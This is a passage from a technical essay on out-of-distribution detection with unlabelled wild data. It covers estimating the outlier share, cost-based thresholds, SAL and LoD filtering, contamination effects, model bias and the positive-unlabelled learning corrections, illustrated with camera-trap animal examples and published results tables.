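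Irreducibility seems plausible for whole photographs, because some pictures of elephants are so clear that they could not show any other species. But a detector reduces each photograph to a few features or a single score, which can only increase the overlap between species.

If irreducibility fails, a lower limit on π remains. The flagged share gives

π ≥ (q − a)/(1 − a)

which is where the 0.053 in the first example came from. Blanchard and colleagues prove that there is no matching upper limit. Apart from special cases, such as a finite set of possible inputs, no method can give a useful upper confidence limit on π that is valid for every distribution. Outliers can always resemble ID inputs so closely that a given sample doesn't reveal them. A team can therefore establish that its wild data contain outliers, but not that they contain few.

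Even this "lower limit" can exceed the true share if only daylight elephants have labels, because the calculation then counts night-time elephants as outliers.

*FlexUOD* (2025), a paper on finding outliers in unlabelled image collections, describes the outlier share as crucial and often overlooked. Methods that estimate this share, π, need the irreducibility assumption, a different assumption, or some labels.

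### Where should the cut-off go?

Even a team that knew π and both distributions would have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate in exchange for fewer misses, which depends on how harmful each error is. Let c_miss be the harm from accepting an outlier and c_fa the harm from rejecting an ID input.

Among inputs that look like x, outliers occur in proportion to π · p_out(x) and ID inputs in proportion to (1 − π) · p_in(x). Accepting x is a mistake if it is an outlier, and rejecting it is a mistake if it is ID. So rejecting has the lower expected cost when

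π · p_out(x) · c_miss > (1 − π) · p_in(x) · c_fa

or, after dividing,

p_out(x)/p_in(x) > (1 − π)c_fa / (πc_miss)

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows that it is also the best score for a team that fixes its false alarm rate and wants as few misses as possible. The two aims lead to the same ranking of inputs and differ only in the threshold. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) and *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derive broader rules that also reject ID inputs the classifier is likely to mislabel.

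With equal costs, the cut-off on the ratio is 9 at π = 0.1 and 99 at π = 0.01, so rarer outliers require stronger evidence. Unequal costs can matter as much. In the village alarm, accepting a giraffe as a leopard causes a false alarm, while rejecting a real elephant lets it enter without a warning. At π = 0.1, the cut-off rises from 9 to 90 if the missed elephant is ten times as bad as the false alarm, and falls to 0.9 if the false alarm is ten times as bad as the missed elephant.

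A rule that always rejects 5% of ID inputs ignores all of this. For example, suppose an unfamiliarity score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for ID inputs and 3 for outliers. Suppose also that rejecting an ID input and accepting an outlier are equally bad. The rule then always puts the cut-off at 1.64.

| π | Best cut-off | Errors per 10,000 inputs, best cut-off | Errors per 10,000 inputs, 95% rule |
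|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.03 | about 60 | about 500 |
| 0.1 | 2.23 | about 340 | about 540 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | about 670 | about 690 |

The rule does well when outliers are common, and in this example it is exactly right at π = 0.39. At π = 0.01 it makes eight times as many errors as necessary, nearly all of them false alarms.

The obstacle to doing better, as *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) notes, is that p_out is hard to obtain. Wild data offer a partial way round it. Since p_wild = (1 − π)p_in + πp_out, the team can eliminate p_out from the inequality and reject x when

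p_wild(x)/p_in(x) > (1 − π)(1 + c_fa/c_miss)

This version is much less sensitive to π. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the cut-off is 2(1 − π), or 1.8 at π = 0.1. A team that wrongly believed π was 0.05 or 0.2 would use 1.9 or 1.6. In the example above, that would move the cut on the score from 2.23 to only 2.27 or 2.15. So a rough guess at π can be good enough to place a cut-off, though it is far too rough to calculate a miss rate.

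The threshold is hard to choose because the team needs an accurate value of p_wild/p_in where labelled ID inputs are scarce. At π = 0.1, only 1.3% of ID inputs score above the best cut-off. A network trained to tell labelled inputs from wild ones can estimate the ratio, but any error in the estimate produces an error 1/π times as large in p_out/p_in.

Ranking inputs is easier than choosing a threshold. Blanchard and colleagues note that p_wild/p_in equals (1 − π) + π · p_out/p_in, so both ratios rank inputs the same way for any π above zero. With enough data, a detector can learn the best possible ranking from contaminated data even if π is unknown.

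The inequality also applies to the filtering threshold, but there the harm comes from a wrong training label or a lost training example. A team can't know how much harm either does until it has trained the detector and tested it on labelled outliers.

### What SAL's filter marks

Du and colleagues suggest the same 95% rule for SAL's filtering threshold, T. They measured the filter's errors with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and Textures, photographs of surfaces and patterns, as the outliers. They could do this because they had mixed the wild data themselves and knew which images were outliers. The purity column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of candidate outliers that are actual outliers: πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

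| π | Outliers missed by the filter | ID inputs wrongly marked | Purity of the candidates | FPR95 of the final detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37% | 3.1% | 52% | 5.77% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 3.7% | 68% | 5.73% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 4.5% | 81% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.7% | 94% | 5.64% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 4.7% | 97% | 5.79% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 4.8% | 99% | 5.88% |

The false alarm rate stays below 5% throughout, as the rule is meant to ensure, but the miss rate ranges from 20% to 37%. Du and colleagues also list results for π = 1, where the filter misses 29% of the outliers and the final FPR95 is 5.92%. They report a false alarm rate of 4.8% for this case, but wild data with π = 1 contain no ID inputs, so that figure must come from other ID images or be a mistake.

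The miss rate also depends on the classifier. With the same outliers at π = 0.1, switching from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 cut the share of outliers the filter missed from 30% to 17%, and the share of ID inputs it wrongly marked from 3.7% to 1.8%. Purity rose from 68% to 84%.

A team in the field could not have filled in most of this table. At π = 0.1, the filter flagged about 10.3% of the wild data. With a false alarm rate of 3.7%, that figure is consistent with the true miss rate of 30%, but it is equally consistent with a filter that misses no outliers at π = 0.069.

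Purity falls quickly as outliers become rarer. Du and colleagues tested nothing below π = 0.05, so any figure for π = 0.01 is an extrapolation. If the error rates stayed the same as at 0.05, a batch of 10,000 wild inputs would yield 63 real outliers and 307 wrongly marked ID inputs, a purity of 17%. To restore 68% purity while catching 70% of the outliers, the filter could wrongly mark only about 0.3% of ID inputs. The team would have to set T using roughly the 80 highest-scoring images among its 25,000 labelled ones, and a stricter T would probably miss more outliers.

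The stopping rule in *Medix* has a similar problem. Abbas and colleagues chose both ε and k, the number of wild inputs removed in each round, to maximise OOD performance, which requires labelled outliers. They tried values of k from 4,000 to 20,000. If 25,000 ID images made up 90% of the wild data, there would be about 2,800 outliers, so removing 4,000 inputs in one round would discard at least 1,200 ID images.

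Their main experiments use π = 0.5, which is more favourable. The theory is also uninformative when outliers are rare. Its bound on the share of outliers that the ideal filter misses includes the term (1 − π)/(2π), which is 0.5 at π = 0.5 but 4.5 at π = 0.1. Since a share can never exceed 1, this term alone makes the bound useless whenever π is below one third.

### How much contamination can the detector tolerate?

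The last column of SAL's table suggests that, at least on this test, a poor filter does little harm to the detector trained in the second stage. The final FPR95 stays between 5.64% and 5.92% across all the values of π that Du and colleagues tested. At π = 0.05, nearly half of the candidates are ID images with the wrong label, and the detector does about as well as it does with almost pure candidates.

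This is partly because SAL discards the outliers its filter misses, so the detector isn't trained to treat them as familiar. The filter catches 63% of the outliers, which may be plenty for training because they come from the same collection as the test outliers.

Du and colleagues also tried adding the wild inputs below T to the training data as ID examples. With Textures as the outliers and π = 0.1, about 3% of these inputs would be outliers that the threshold missed. FPR95 still improved on Textures, from 5.73% to 4.71%, but it worsened on house numbers, from 0.07% to 1.23%.

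The wrongly marked ID images may do little harm for a different reason. If they were a random sample of ID images, the candidates would be a mixture like the wild data, but with a larger share of outliers. The ranking argument would then apply, and FPR95 depends only on the ranking.

However, they are the ID images with the most unusual gradients rather than a random sample, and the detector may well learn to reject images like them. At π = 0.1, such images are almost nine times as common among the candidates as in the labelled data, so a flexible enough detector would treat them as outliers. But they make up only 3.7% of ID inputs, so a detector could reject all of them without affecting its FPR95, which allows 5% to be rejected. This would explain the flat results, though Du and colleagues did not test it.

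Other results from the same paper show less tolerance:

- With Places365, a collection of scenes, as the outliers, FPR95 falls from 6.21% at π = 0.05 to 3.53% at 0.1 and 1.27% at 0.5. A higher π improves the purity and also supplies more outliers, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters.
- When Du and colleagues replaced the filtering score with GradNorm, an older score based on the size of an input's gradient, FPR95 on Textures rose from 5.73% to 50.39%.
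- The random labels that did so badly on average raised it to 54.86%.

The second stage therefore cannot make up for every poor filter. Du and colleagues don't report the purity of the candidates in the last two experiments, so it is unclear how much contamination makes the detector fail.

Contamination in the other direction, with outliers among the supposed ID data, appears to be much more harmful. Li, Kang and Kim (2025), in *Beyond Clean Training Data*, study detectors whose ID training sets contain hidden outliers. In one experiment, they mixed handwritten letters into a training set of handwritten digits and gave the letters random digit labels. On clean data, two of the detectors had an AUROC of 100%. The supplement to *Beyond Clean Training Data* gives the results for contaminated data:

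| Letters in the training set | AUROC, DB | AUROC, VOS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 78.1% | 84.8% |
| 2% | 75.7% | 82.3% |
| 5% | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| 10% | 52.1% | 60.5% |

DB relies on a network that learns to reconstruct its training images, and VOS generates artificial outliers to train on. With 10% letters in the training data, DB is barely better than chance. The test outliers are also letters, so the detectors have learned to treat them as ID. The networks and datasets differ from SAL's, so the two sets of results are not a controlled comparison. But they suggest that a few outliers labelled as ID can harm detection more than many ID inputs labelled as outliers.

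Anomaly detection on data other than images shows a similar pattern. *IMPACT* (2026), on time series, finds that detectors trained on contaminated data miss more anomalies, and that most methods get steadily worse as contamination increases. Its proposed method relabels suspected anomalies in the training data, and on two datasets it performs better as contamination increases. *ContraLog* (2026) tests a detector for computer logs and reports moderate losses with up to 2% contamination and a steeper decline from 3%. At 5%, the F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, falls to 62.12%.

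*ContraLog* suggests labelling a few anomalies by hand to set the threshold. Some studies of contamination assume such labels exist. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) contaminates its detectors' training data at rates from 1% to 10%, but picks each detector's threshold on a clean, labelled validation set. This is a fair way to isolate the damage done in training. A team without labelled anomalies couldn't choose its thresholds that way, and its results could be worse.

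Contamination can also distort the false alarm rate, the one quantity that ID data alone are supposed to determine. Suppose 2% of a team's "ID" reference images are outliers, all with high unfamiliarity scores. A cut-off that rejects the top 5% of the reference set rejects those outliers and only about 3% of the true ID images. The false alarm rate is lower than intended, and the detector misses more outliers than it would with the correct cut-off. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, observe this effect in experiments on real data. They propose labelling a small number of the most suspicious reference images and removing any outliers found.

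## How does bias toward in-distribution data shift the threshold?

A detector can learn to accept outliers if some are hidden among its labelled data. Geng and colleagues say that even clean labelled data can have this effect by dominating what the model learns, which they call the "model-bias issue". They see it in joint training, which WOODS uses, and consider it worse in two-step methods such as SAL.

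The definition combines a cause, the dominance of labelled ID data, with an effect, outliers that look familiar. Geng and colleagues don't measure either one separately, and "dominate" could mean several things that affect the threshold differently. There may be more labelled images than outliers, the loss may give the labelled images more weight, or the network may have trained on labelled images alone before outliers were added.

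Geng and colleagues use "model bias" to mean only a model's tendency to classify outliers as ID. "Bias" has other, more common meanings. In statistics, a method is biased if its estimates are wrong on average, like the estimate of π that comes out at 0.05 instead of 0.1 when hippos look like rhinos. Social bias means that a system treats some groups worse than others.

### A filter that knows only ID classes

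SAL and *Medix* both compute their filtering gradients with a classifier trained only on labelled ID data. If the ID classes are the Big Five, the classifier can only label a cheetah as one of those five animals, and the filter misses the cheetah if the classifier confidently labels it "leopard".

Besides overconfidence, outliers can get familiar scores because the classifier may no longer represent the features that would distinguish them. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, rewards a network for telling its classes apart. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) points out that this loss therefore provides no gradient to preserve features that all the classes share. Every photograph of the Big Five shows an animal with legs and a head, so a classifier could ignore legs and heads and recognise rhinos by their bulk and grey colour. It might then mistake a grey delivery van for a rhino.

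In the extreme case, called neural collapse, the network maps all photographs of a class to a single point in its feature space. With five classes and 128 features, the photographs would vary along only four directions and be constant along the other 124. This is ideal for classification, but the detector would miss an outlier that differs from the Big Five only in ways the network has discarded.

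Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a network trained on a single domain, such as medical scans or satellite images, can lose all information about that domain. This happens when the network keeps only the information it needs to predict the class and the domain features are independent of the class features. In their experiments, models trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, although a person would easily tell the two apart.

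The proof describes an ideal that real networks only approach. A detector with no information at all would accept about 95% of outliers at this threshold, so an FPR95 of 53% means that a good deal of domain information survives. The researchers acknowledge that compression is usually partial. They also compared two kinds of features on outliers from outside the domain and on unknown classes within it:

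| Features | FPR95, outside the domain | FPR95, unknown classes within it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on varied images, no further training | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| ResNet, pre-trained and then fine-tuned on the ID classes | 38.9% | 61.8% |

Training on the ID classes makes a detector better at catching unknown classes that resemble them but worse at catching all others. A camera-trap team would miss fewer cheetahs but more vans. Yang, Kar and colleagues add that this failure rarely appears when the ID data cover many domains, as CIFAR does. Because most experiments on wild data use CIFAR, the problem may be worse for a narrow collection such as the Big Five than their results suggest.

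Still, a classifier that has seen only ID data can react to outliers. In a preliminary experiment for *Medix*, Abbas and colleagues gradually added pictures of house numbers to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. As they did, the distance between the mixture's median gradient and the average ID gradient rose steadily. However, house numbers are easy to detect as outliers, and the experiment shows a change in the mixture as a whole, not that the gradients can identify each outlier.

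SAL's second stage weights the labelled images and the candidate outliers equally, and Du and colleagues give the loss for separating them ten times the weight of the classification loss. But this stage starts from the classifier trained on ID data and never uses the outliers the filter missed, so model bias would have to come mainly from the filter and from the features the detector inherits.

### Joint training, where ID images outnumber outliers

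In joint training, the network trains on wild data from the start, but few of the images are outliers. A WOODS batch contains 128 labelled and 128 wild images, so at π = 0.1 about 13 of the 256 are outliers. LoD, which trains on all the wild data as one extra class, uses batches of 128 with three labelled images for each wild one. At the same π, a batch has 96 labelled images, about 29 wild ID images and about three outliers.

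These numbers matter less than how the loss weights the images. If the loss averages the labelled and wild images separately, the 32 wild images together count as much as the 96 labelled ones. If it takes one average over the whole batch, the wild images together count a third as much as the labelled ones. Geng and colleagues' published formula for LoD uses separate averages.

During training, WOODS adjusts its penalty for rejecting labelled ID images instead of using a fixed weight. This stops the labelled data from continually pushing the threshold towards accepting everything, although the data can still shape the features.

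### Missed outliers and false alarms

Training mostly on ID data can distort a filter in two ways, which push its errors in opposite directions. The first occurs when the network learns to treat outliers as ID. In a filter that normally gives unfamiliar inputs high scores, the scores of these outliers fall into the ID range, so the filter misses more of them.

The network has already fitted the labelled training images, so it can also give them somewhat lower scores than new photographs of the same animals. If a team then sets T so that 95% of these training images score below it, more than 5% of new ID images will exceed it. This T is too strict, so it raises more false alarms but also catches some outliers that a correct threshold would miss.

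Suppose scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 for new ID images and 3 for outliers. In the table below, the first distortion lowers the outliers' mean to 2, and the second lowers the training images' mean to −0.5.

| Situation | T | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 1.64 | 5% | 9% |
| Outliers look familiar | 1.64 | 5% | 36% |
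| Training images look too familiar | 1.14 | 13% | 3% |
| Both | 1.14 | 13% | 20% |

The miss rate is lower with both distortions than with familiar-looking outliers alone. If a team corrected T with fresh ID images, false alarms would drop back to 5%, but the miss rate would rise from 20% to 36%.

Labelled images that the team kept out of training would reveal the second distortion, but not the first.

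SAL's results show no sign of an overly strict cut-off, since the filter's false alarm rate stayed below the intended 5%. This is a little surprising, because the classifier gets about a quarter of new CIFAR-100 images wrong and presumably fits its training images much better. SAL's reliance on predicted labels may partly explain the result. It lets the cheetah go undetected, but it would also keep confidently misclassified elephants from setting off false alarms.

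The filter's miss rate of 20% to 37% is consistent with model bias, but ID images and outliers would overlap somewhat even without it.

### How the weight of the wild data moves the cut-off

The effect of unequal weights can be calculated exactly for an ideal classifier. Suppose a network learns to tell labelled ID images from wild ones and outputs the probability s that an image is wild. In the loss, the labelled data have a total weight of 1 and the wild data a total weight of w.

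At any image x, the cross-entropy loss is then

−p_in(x) log(1 − s) − w · p_wild(x) log s

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

p_in(x)/(1 − s) = w · p_wild(x)/s

With r for the ratio p_wild(x)/p_in(x), the solution is

s = wr/(1 + wr)

If missing an outlier and rejecting an ID image are equally bad, the best policy is to reject an image when r exceeds 2(1 − π), as derived earlier. Putting this value into the formula for s gives the best cut-off on the network's output:

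s* = 2w(1 − π) / (1 + 2w(1 − π))

When π = 0.1 and w = 1, s* is 1.8/2.8, or 0.64. When w = 1/3, it is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. These weights correspond to the two ways of averaging a batch with three labelled images for each wild one. The obvious cut-off of 0.5 is therefore too low in the first case and too high in the second.

When w = 1, a photograph that is twice as likely to occur among outliers as among ID images has a ratio r of 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 and an s of 0.52. The cut-off of 0.5 rejects it, although there is an 82% chance that it shows one of the Big Five.

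When w = 1/3, a photograph that is 20 times as likely among outliers as among in-distribution images has r = 2.9 and s = 0.49. The detector therefore accepts it, even though it has a 69% probability of being an outlier. Geng and colleagues describe this pattern, which here comes entirely from the weights.

The next table shows the results of applying the cut-off of 0.5 at π = 0.1 to the earlier undistorted normal distributions. The likelihood ratio is again p_out/p_in.

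| w | Best cut-off s* | Likelihood ratio above which 0.5 rejects | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Errors per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 6.7% | 7% | about 670 |
| 0.56 | 0.50 | 9 | 1.3% | 22% | about 340 |
| 1/3 | 0.375 | 21 | 0.6% | 31% | about 370 |
| 1/10 | 0.15 | 91 | 0.1% | 50% | about 510 |

A cut-off of 0.5 is right only when w = 1/(2(1 − π)), which is about 0.56 here. Giving the labelled data three times the weight of the wild data raises the miss rate from 22% to 31%, but the total number of errors hardly changes because false alarms become rarer. Equal weights increase total errors more, by adding false alarms. Overweighting the labelled data is therefore a problem mainly when misses matter more than false alarms or the imbalance is extreme.

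The same calculation applies to an idealised form of WOODS. The 5% limit determines its penalty on false alarms, which has the same role as 1/w. In this example the limit corresponds to a weight of about 0.95, so WOODS would reject more inputs than a rule that weights both errors equally.

The weight does not affect the ranking, because s increases with r whatever w is, so all four rows have the same AUROC and FPR95. If model bias came only from the weights, a team could correct it by moving the cut-off, without retraining. But if the network has lost the features that distinguish a van from a rhino, both get the same score and no cut-off can separate them. Real networks may have both problems at once, since three outliers per batch with little weight may not be enough for the network to learn r accurately.

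### The correction from positive-unlabelled learning

This calculation is closely related to a result in Elkan and Noto's *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008). Their example was a database of about 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. Nobody keeps a list of the proteins that don't belong in it, so Elkan and Noto trained a classifier to tell listed proteins from unlabelled ones, some of which also belonged in the database.

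Let g(x) be the probability that an example has a label, and c the share of all positives that have one. If the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, then

probability that x is positive = g(x)/c

The classifier's output, g, is too low by a constant factor c, so the natural cut-off is 0.5c instead of 0.5. In the OOD setting, the positives are ID images and g is 1 − s.

But the 0.5c rule gives a higher cut-off than s*. With w = 1 and π = 0.1, there are 0.9 wild ID images for every labelled one, so c is 1/1.9, or 0.526. The rule then accepts an image when g is above 0.263 and rejects it when s is above 0.74, whereas the best cut-off for wild images was 0.64. The rule's cut-off is higher because it counts the labelled images as part of the population. Outliers make up only 5% of the labelled and wild images together, so an image needs a higher s to be rejected.

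A camera-trap team only needs decisions about wild images. For these, Elkan and Noto have another formula:

probability that an unlabelled x is positive = ((1 − c)/c) · (g(x)/(1 − g(x)))

Setting this to one half gives exactly s*. With c = 0.526, the first factor is 0.9, and the equation holds at g = 0.36, or s = 0.64.

To use either formula, the team needs c, which depends on the unknown π. Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging g over held-out labelled examples. In an artificial test with 20 such examples, they got 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. However, the derivation assumes that a labelled example could not have been a negative, so it does not hold when the classes overlap. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) also presents this estimate as one for separable classes.

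For the normal distributions above, the average of g would be about 0.517 instead of 0.526, even with unlimited data, so the team would estimate π as 0.067 instead of 0.1. This error hardly affects the cut-off, which moves from 0.643 to 0.651, but it would matter much more for estimating a miss rate.

In *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2014), du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama reach the same cut-off through costs. In the notation used here, they show that the overall error rate equals

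2(1 − π) · R_in + R_wild − (1 − π)

where R_in is the false alarm rate and R_wild the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts. At π = 0.1, the labelled data should therefore have 1.8 times the weight of the wild data, which is w = 0.56 again. Their analysis also gives a useful way to read the wrong weights. With w = 1/3 and a cut-off of 0.5, the detector behaves as if outliers made up 4.5% of the wild data instead of 10%. With w = 1, it behaves as if they made up half.

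They also found that ID dominance can be far more damaging with some losses than with others. They used handwritten zeros as the positives and another digit as the negatives, reduced each image to two numbers, and trained with the correct weights. When 90% of the unlabelled images were zeros, the commonly used hinge loss gave an error rate of 9.92% for eight of the nine digit pairs, about the same as accepting every image. With the ramp loss, the error rate ranged from 1.38% to 8.86%.

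The ramp loss is symmetric: an image's losses under the two possible labels always add up to the same total, so the contribution of ID images with the wrong label cancels out. The hinge loss leaves an extra penalty that grows with the ID share. A sufficiently flexible model could still place the boundary correctly even with the hinge loss, so the failure came from the loss and the simple model together. The sigmoid loss in WOODS and SAL is symmetric and does not have this problem.

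All of these corrections need outputs that are accurate probabilities. Elkan and Noto note that many classifiers don't produce them, so they adjust the outputs with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to held-out data. A team could do this without labelled outliers, because s predicts whether an image came from the labelled or the wild set, which the team knows for every image.

The assumption of random labelling is harder to satisfy. Suppose night-time elephants are ten times rarer among the labelled ID images than among the wild ones. For a typical night-time elephant that resembles no outlier, r is then 9 instead of 0.9. Its output s is 0.9 at w = 1 and 0.75 at w = 1/3, so even the corrected cut-offs reject it. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* addresses such selective labelling with a more general assumption about which positives receive labels.

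### Is there direct evidence of model bias?

The closest evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who tested two variants of SAL on CIFAR-100 at π = 0.1. One variant used the filtering score alone as the detector, and the other used GradNorm as the filter. The table lists FPR95 for each source of outliers, including LSUN, another collection of scenes.

| Outliers | SAL's filtering score alone | GradNorm filter, then training | Full SAL |
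|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 39.75% | 1.08% | 0.07% |
| Places365 | 35.94% | 62.07% | 3.53% |
| LSUN, cropped | 23.22% | 0.51% | 0.06% |
| LSUN, resized | 32.59% | 5.16% | 0.02% |
| Textures | 36.38% | 50.39% | 5.73% |
| Average | 33.58% | 23.84% | 1.88% |

The filtering score alone comes from a network that has learned only the ID classes, and it ranks many outliers among the ID images. The gap is similar on CIFAR-10, where the average is 16.89% for the score alone and 0.71% for full SAL. Model bias would produce such a gap, but full SAL has also trained on examples of the outliers it will face, which should help whether or not ID data dominated before.

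The GradNorm results suggest that a poor choice of filtering score can do as much damage as anything the network has failed to learn. SAL and GradNorm both filter with a classifier trained only on labelled ID data, yet the final detectors differ greatly on Places365 and Textures. The classifier must therefore hold information that separates many of these outliers, and GradNorm does not use it. On the same two sources, training on GradNorm's candidates gives worse results than using SAL's filtering score directly, with no training on outliers.

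Neither experiment shows a shifted cut-off, because FPR95 resets the threshold for each detector.

The overall results also give little support to Geng and colleagues' view that two-step methods are more affected by this bias. On the same CIFAR-100 benchmark, SAL, a two-step method, has an average FPR95 of 1.88%, while WOODS, which trains jointly, has 7.80%. The methods differ in many other ways, so this does not rule out a larger bias in SAL, but SAL performs better despite any such bias.

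In the LoD experiments, Geng and colleagues varied the ratio of labelled to wild images in each batch from 1:6 to 6:1. FPR95 mostly improved as the share of labelled images rose, whereas it should have worsened if labelled data crowd out the outliers. With Places as the outliers, it fell from 10.50% at 1:6 to 3.34% at 3:1, then rose slightly to 3.91% at 6:1. With Textures, it fell throughout the range, from 8.88% to 3.63%.

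Geng and colleagues interpret this as support for LoD, in which correctly labelled ID images and outliers are supposed to dominate together. The result is also some evidence against the simpler idea that more labelled ID data is harmful in itself, but it is not a clean test of that idea. If the loss uses separate averages, as printed, changing the ratio leaves w at 1 and only changes how many images of each kind go into each average.

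No published study appears to isolate model bias. An experiment could do so by changing only w, with the images, network and outlier share fixed, and measuring AUROC as well as misses and false alarms at a fixed cut-off. If AUROC stayed constant while the errors followed the formula for s, the bias would be a shift that a better cut-off could correct. If AUROC fell as the labelled data gained weight, the network would be getting worse at recognising outliers. The difference should be easiest to see with outliers from classes similar to the ID classes, because these outliers are harder to detect than house numbers.

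### Label blindness

Features can also miss outliers because the labels had too little influence. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call this "label blindness". It affects detectors that learn from ID images without class labels by training on a substitute task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated.

The argument mirrors the one about domain features. Suppose an image contains two independent kinds of information, and the substitute task needs only one. A network that keeps only what the task requires will discard the other. If the class labels depend entirely on the discarded part, the features contain no information about class, and no score based on them can detect an unknown class. Choosing different in-distribution classes doesn't help, because the substitute task stays the same. Real features are rarely completely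 independent, so the researchers also consider an approximate version, in which detection is unreliable instead of impossible.

To test for it, they randomly split the classes of a single dataset into 75% ID and 25% outliers. In a dataset of faces sorted by expression, the outliers were expressions missing from training. One of the detectors trained without labels used SimCLR, which trains a network to match altered versions of the same image, and scored each test image by its distance to nearby training images. The table compares its AUROC with that of an ordinary classifier's largest softmax probability.

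| Dataset | SimCLR, no labels | Classifier trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 52.0% | 70.8% |
| Car models | 52.5% | 69.2% |
| Food | 61.1% | 78.8% |

On faces and cars, the unlabelled detector is close to chance. SimCLR can learn to recognise a face without learning whether it looks angry. The classifier does better but is still weak, with an FPR95 of 88.2% on faces. Unlabelled detectors do much better when the outliers come from a different dataset, because almost any feature can then separate them from the in-distribution data.

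WOODS, SAL and *Medix* all train on ID labels, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But it suggests that weakening the influence of the labelled data can reduce model bias only up to a point, since the labels may be the only reason the network learns to tell a leopard's rosettes from a cheetah's spots.

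## Does labelling all wild data as one extra class solve both problems?

LoD, short for loss-difference OOD detection, is the method that Geng and colleagues propose against both weaknesses. It gives every wild input the same new label, although the label is wrong for most of them, and then picks out the inputs for which a network learned that label easily. With the Big Five as the K = 5 known classes, it works as follows:

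1. Label every wild photograph "class 6" (class K + 1 in general), whatever it shows.
2. Train a six-class network on the labelled and wild photographs together, with the usual cross-entropy loss.
3. In each epoch, or pass through the data, record the loss of every wild photograph. This is −log s, where s is the probability that the network gives to class 6.
4. Average each photograph's losses over all 100 epochs.
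5. Split the averages into two groups with K-means, a standard clustering method.
6. Treat the group with the lower losses as the candidate outliers, and train a detector to separate them from the labelled ID data.

The last step is almost the same as SAL's second stage. The six-class network serves only as a filter, and the detector starts from an ordinary classifier trained on ID data.

The label "class 6" is correct for a giraffe, which is not one of the Big Five, but wrong for a wild elephant. LoD therefore turns filtering into the older problem of finding wrong labels in a dataset, and it borrows from an existing method, *CTRL* (Yue and Jha, 2022). *CTRL* looks for mislabelled images by clustering the whole loss curve of each image during training, one class at a time. It tries two or three clusters and takes a vote on each label across up to four stretches of the training. LoD reduces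 each curve to its average and always uses two clusters.

### Why wild ID images keep a higher loss

The labelled elephants train the network to output "elephant", while the wild elephants train it to output "class 6" for photographs that look the same. The network cannot fit both labels well, so its loss on the wild elephants stays substantial. There are no labelled giraffes to train it towards a different class, so its loss on the wild giraffes can fall towards zero.

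An ideal network shows how large the difference should be. If the labelled and wild data have equal weight, the network's output is s = r/(1 + r), where r is again p_wild/p_in. For a photograph that no outlier resembles, r is 1 − π, and the loss is

−log s = log((2 − π)/(1 − π))

That is 0.75 at π = 0.1 and 2.40 at π = 0.9. As π approaches zero it falls only to log 2, or 0.69, so an ideal network would separate clear ID images from clear outliers however rare the outliers were. Ambiguous images fall in between. At π = 0.1, the losses would be:

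| Photograph | p_out/p_in | Ideal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear elephant | 0 | 0.75 |
| Cheetah in bad light | 2 | 0.65 |
| Cheetah in good light | 20 | 0.30 |
| Giraffe | No such ID images | 0 |

The ideal loss always falls as r rises, so it ranks wild images as well as any score can. It also avoids SAL's weakness on outliers that the classifier confidently mislabels. But it depends just as heavily on the labelled and wild ID images having the same distribution. The under-labelled night-time elephants from the earlier example have an ideal loss of 0.11, which is much closer to the giraffes' loss than to the other elephants'.

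Real networks can also memorise individual photographs. No wild photograph of an elephant is identical to a labelled one, so a large enough network could learn which set each photograph came from, and the wild elephants' losses would fall to zero too. LoD relies on this happening late. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. The network first learned to predict the true classes, even for many of the mislabelled images, and only later memorised the wrong labels. Averaging the losses over the whole training run preserves the early difference between them even if it shrinks later.

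### What the early-learning theory proves

Geng and colleagues support this with two results about a much simpler problem. Two classes of points are scattered around the centres v and −v with a small standard deviation σ, where v has length 1. Each label is wrong with probability Δ < 1/2. A linear classifier with weights θ gives a point x the probability 1/(1 + exp(−θᵀx)) of belonging to the class around v, so it should learn weights that point along v.

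Lemma 1, which comes from Liu, Razavian and colleagues, covers the start of training by gradient descent with step size η. If σ is small enough then, with high probability, there is an initial phase of at least the order of 1/η steps in which θ moves by no more than 1 and every step satisfies

−∇L(θ)ᵀv / ‖∇L(θ)‖ ≥ 1/6

The left-hand side is the cosine of the angle between the step and v, so each step is within about 80 degrees of the right direction. This is better than chance, because a random step in a space with many dimensions would be at almost exactly 90 degrees. The lemma holds because all points influence the classifier about equally at first, and most of them have correct labels. Liu, Razavian and colleagues also prove that, with enough dimensions, the classifier eventually memorises every wrong label.

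Proposition 1 then concerns the gap between the average losses of wild ID inputs and wild outliers. With high probability,

average ID loss − average outlier loss ≥ 1 − 2exp(−θᵀv + ½‖θ‖²σ²) − sampling error

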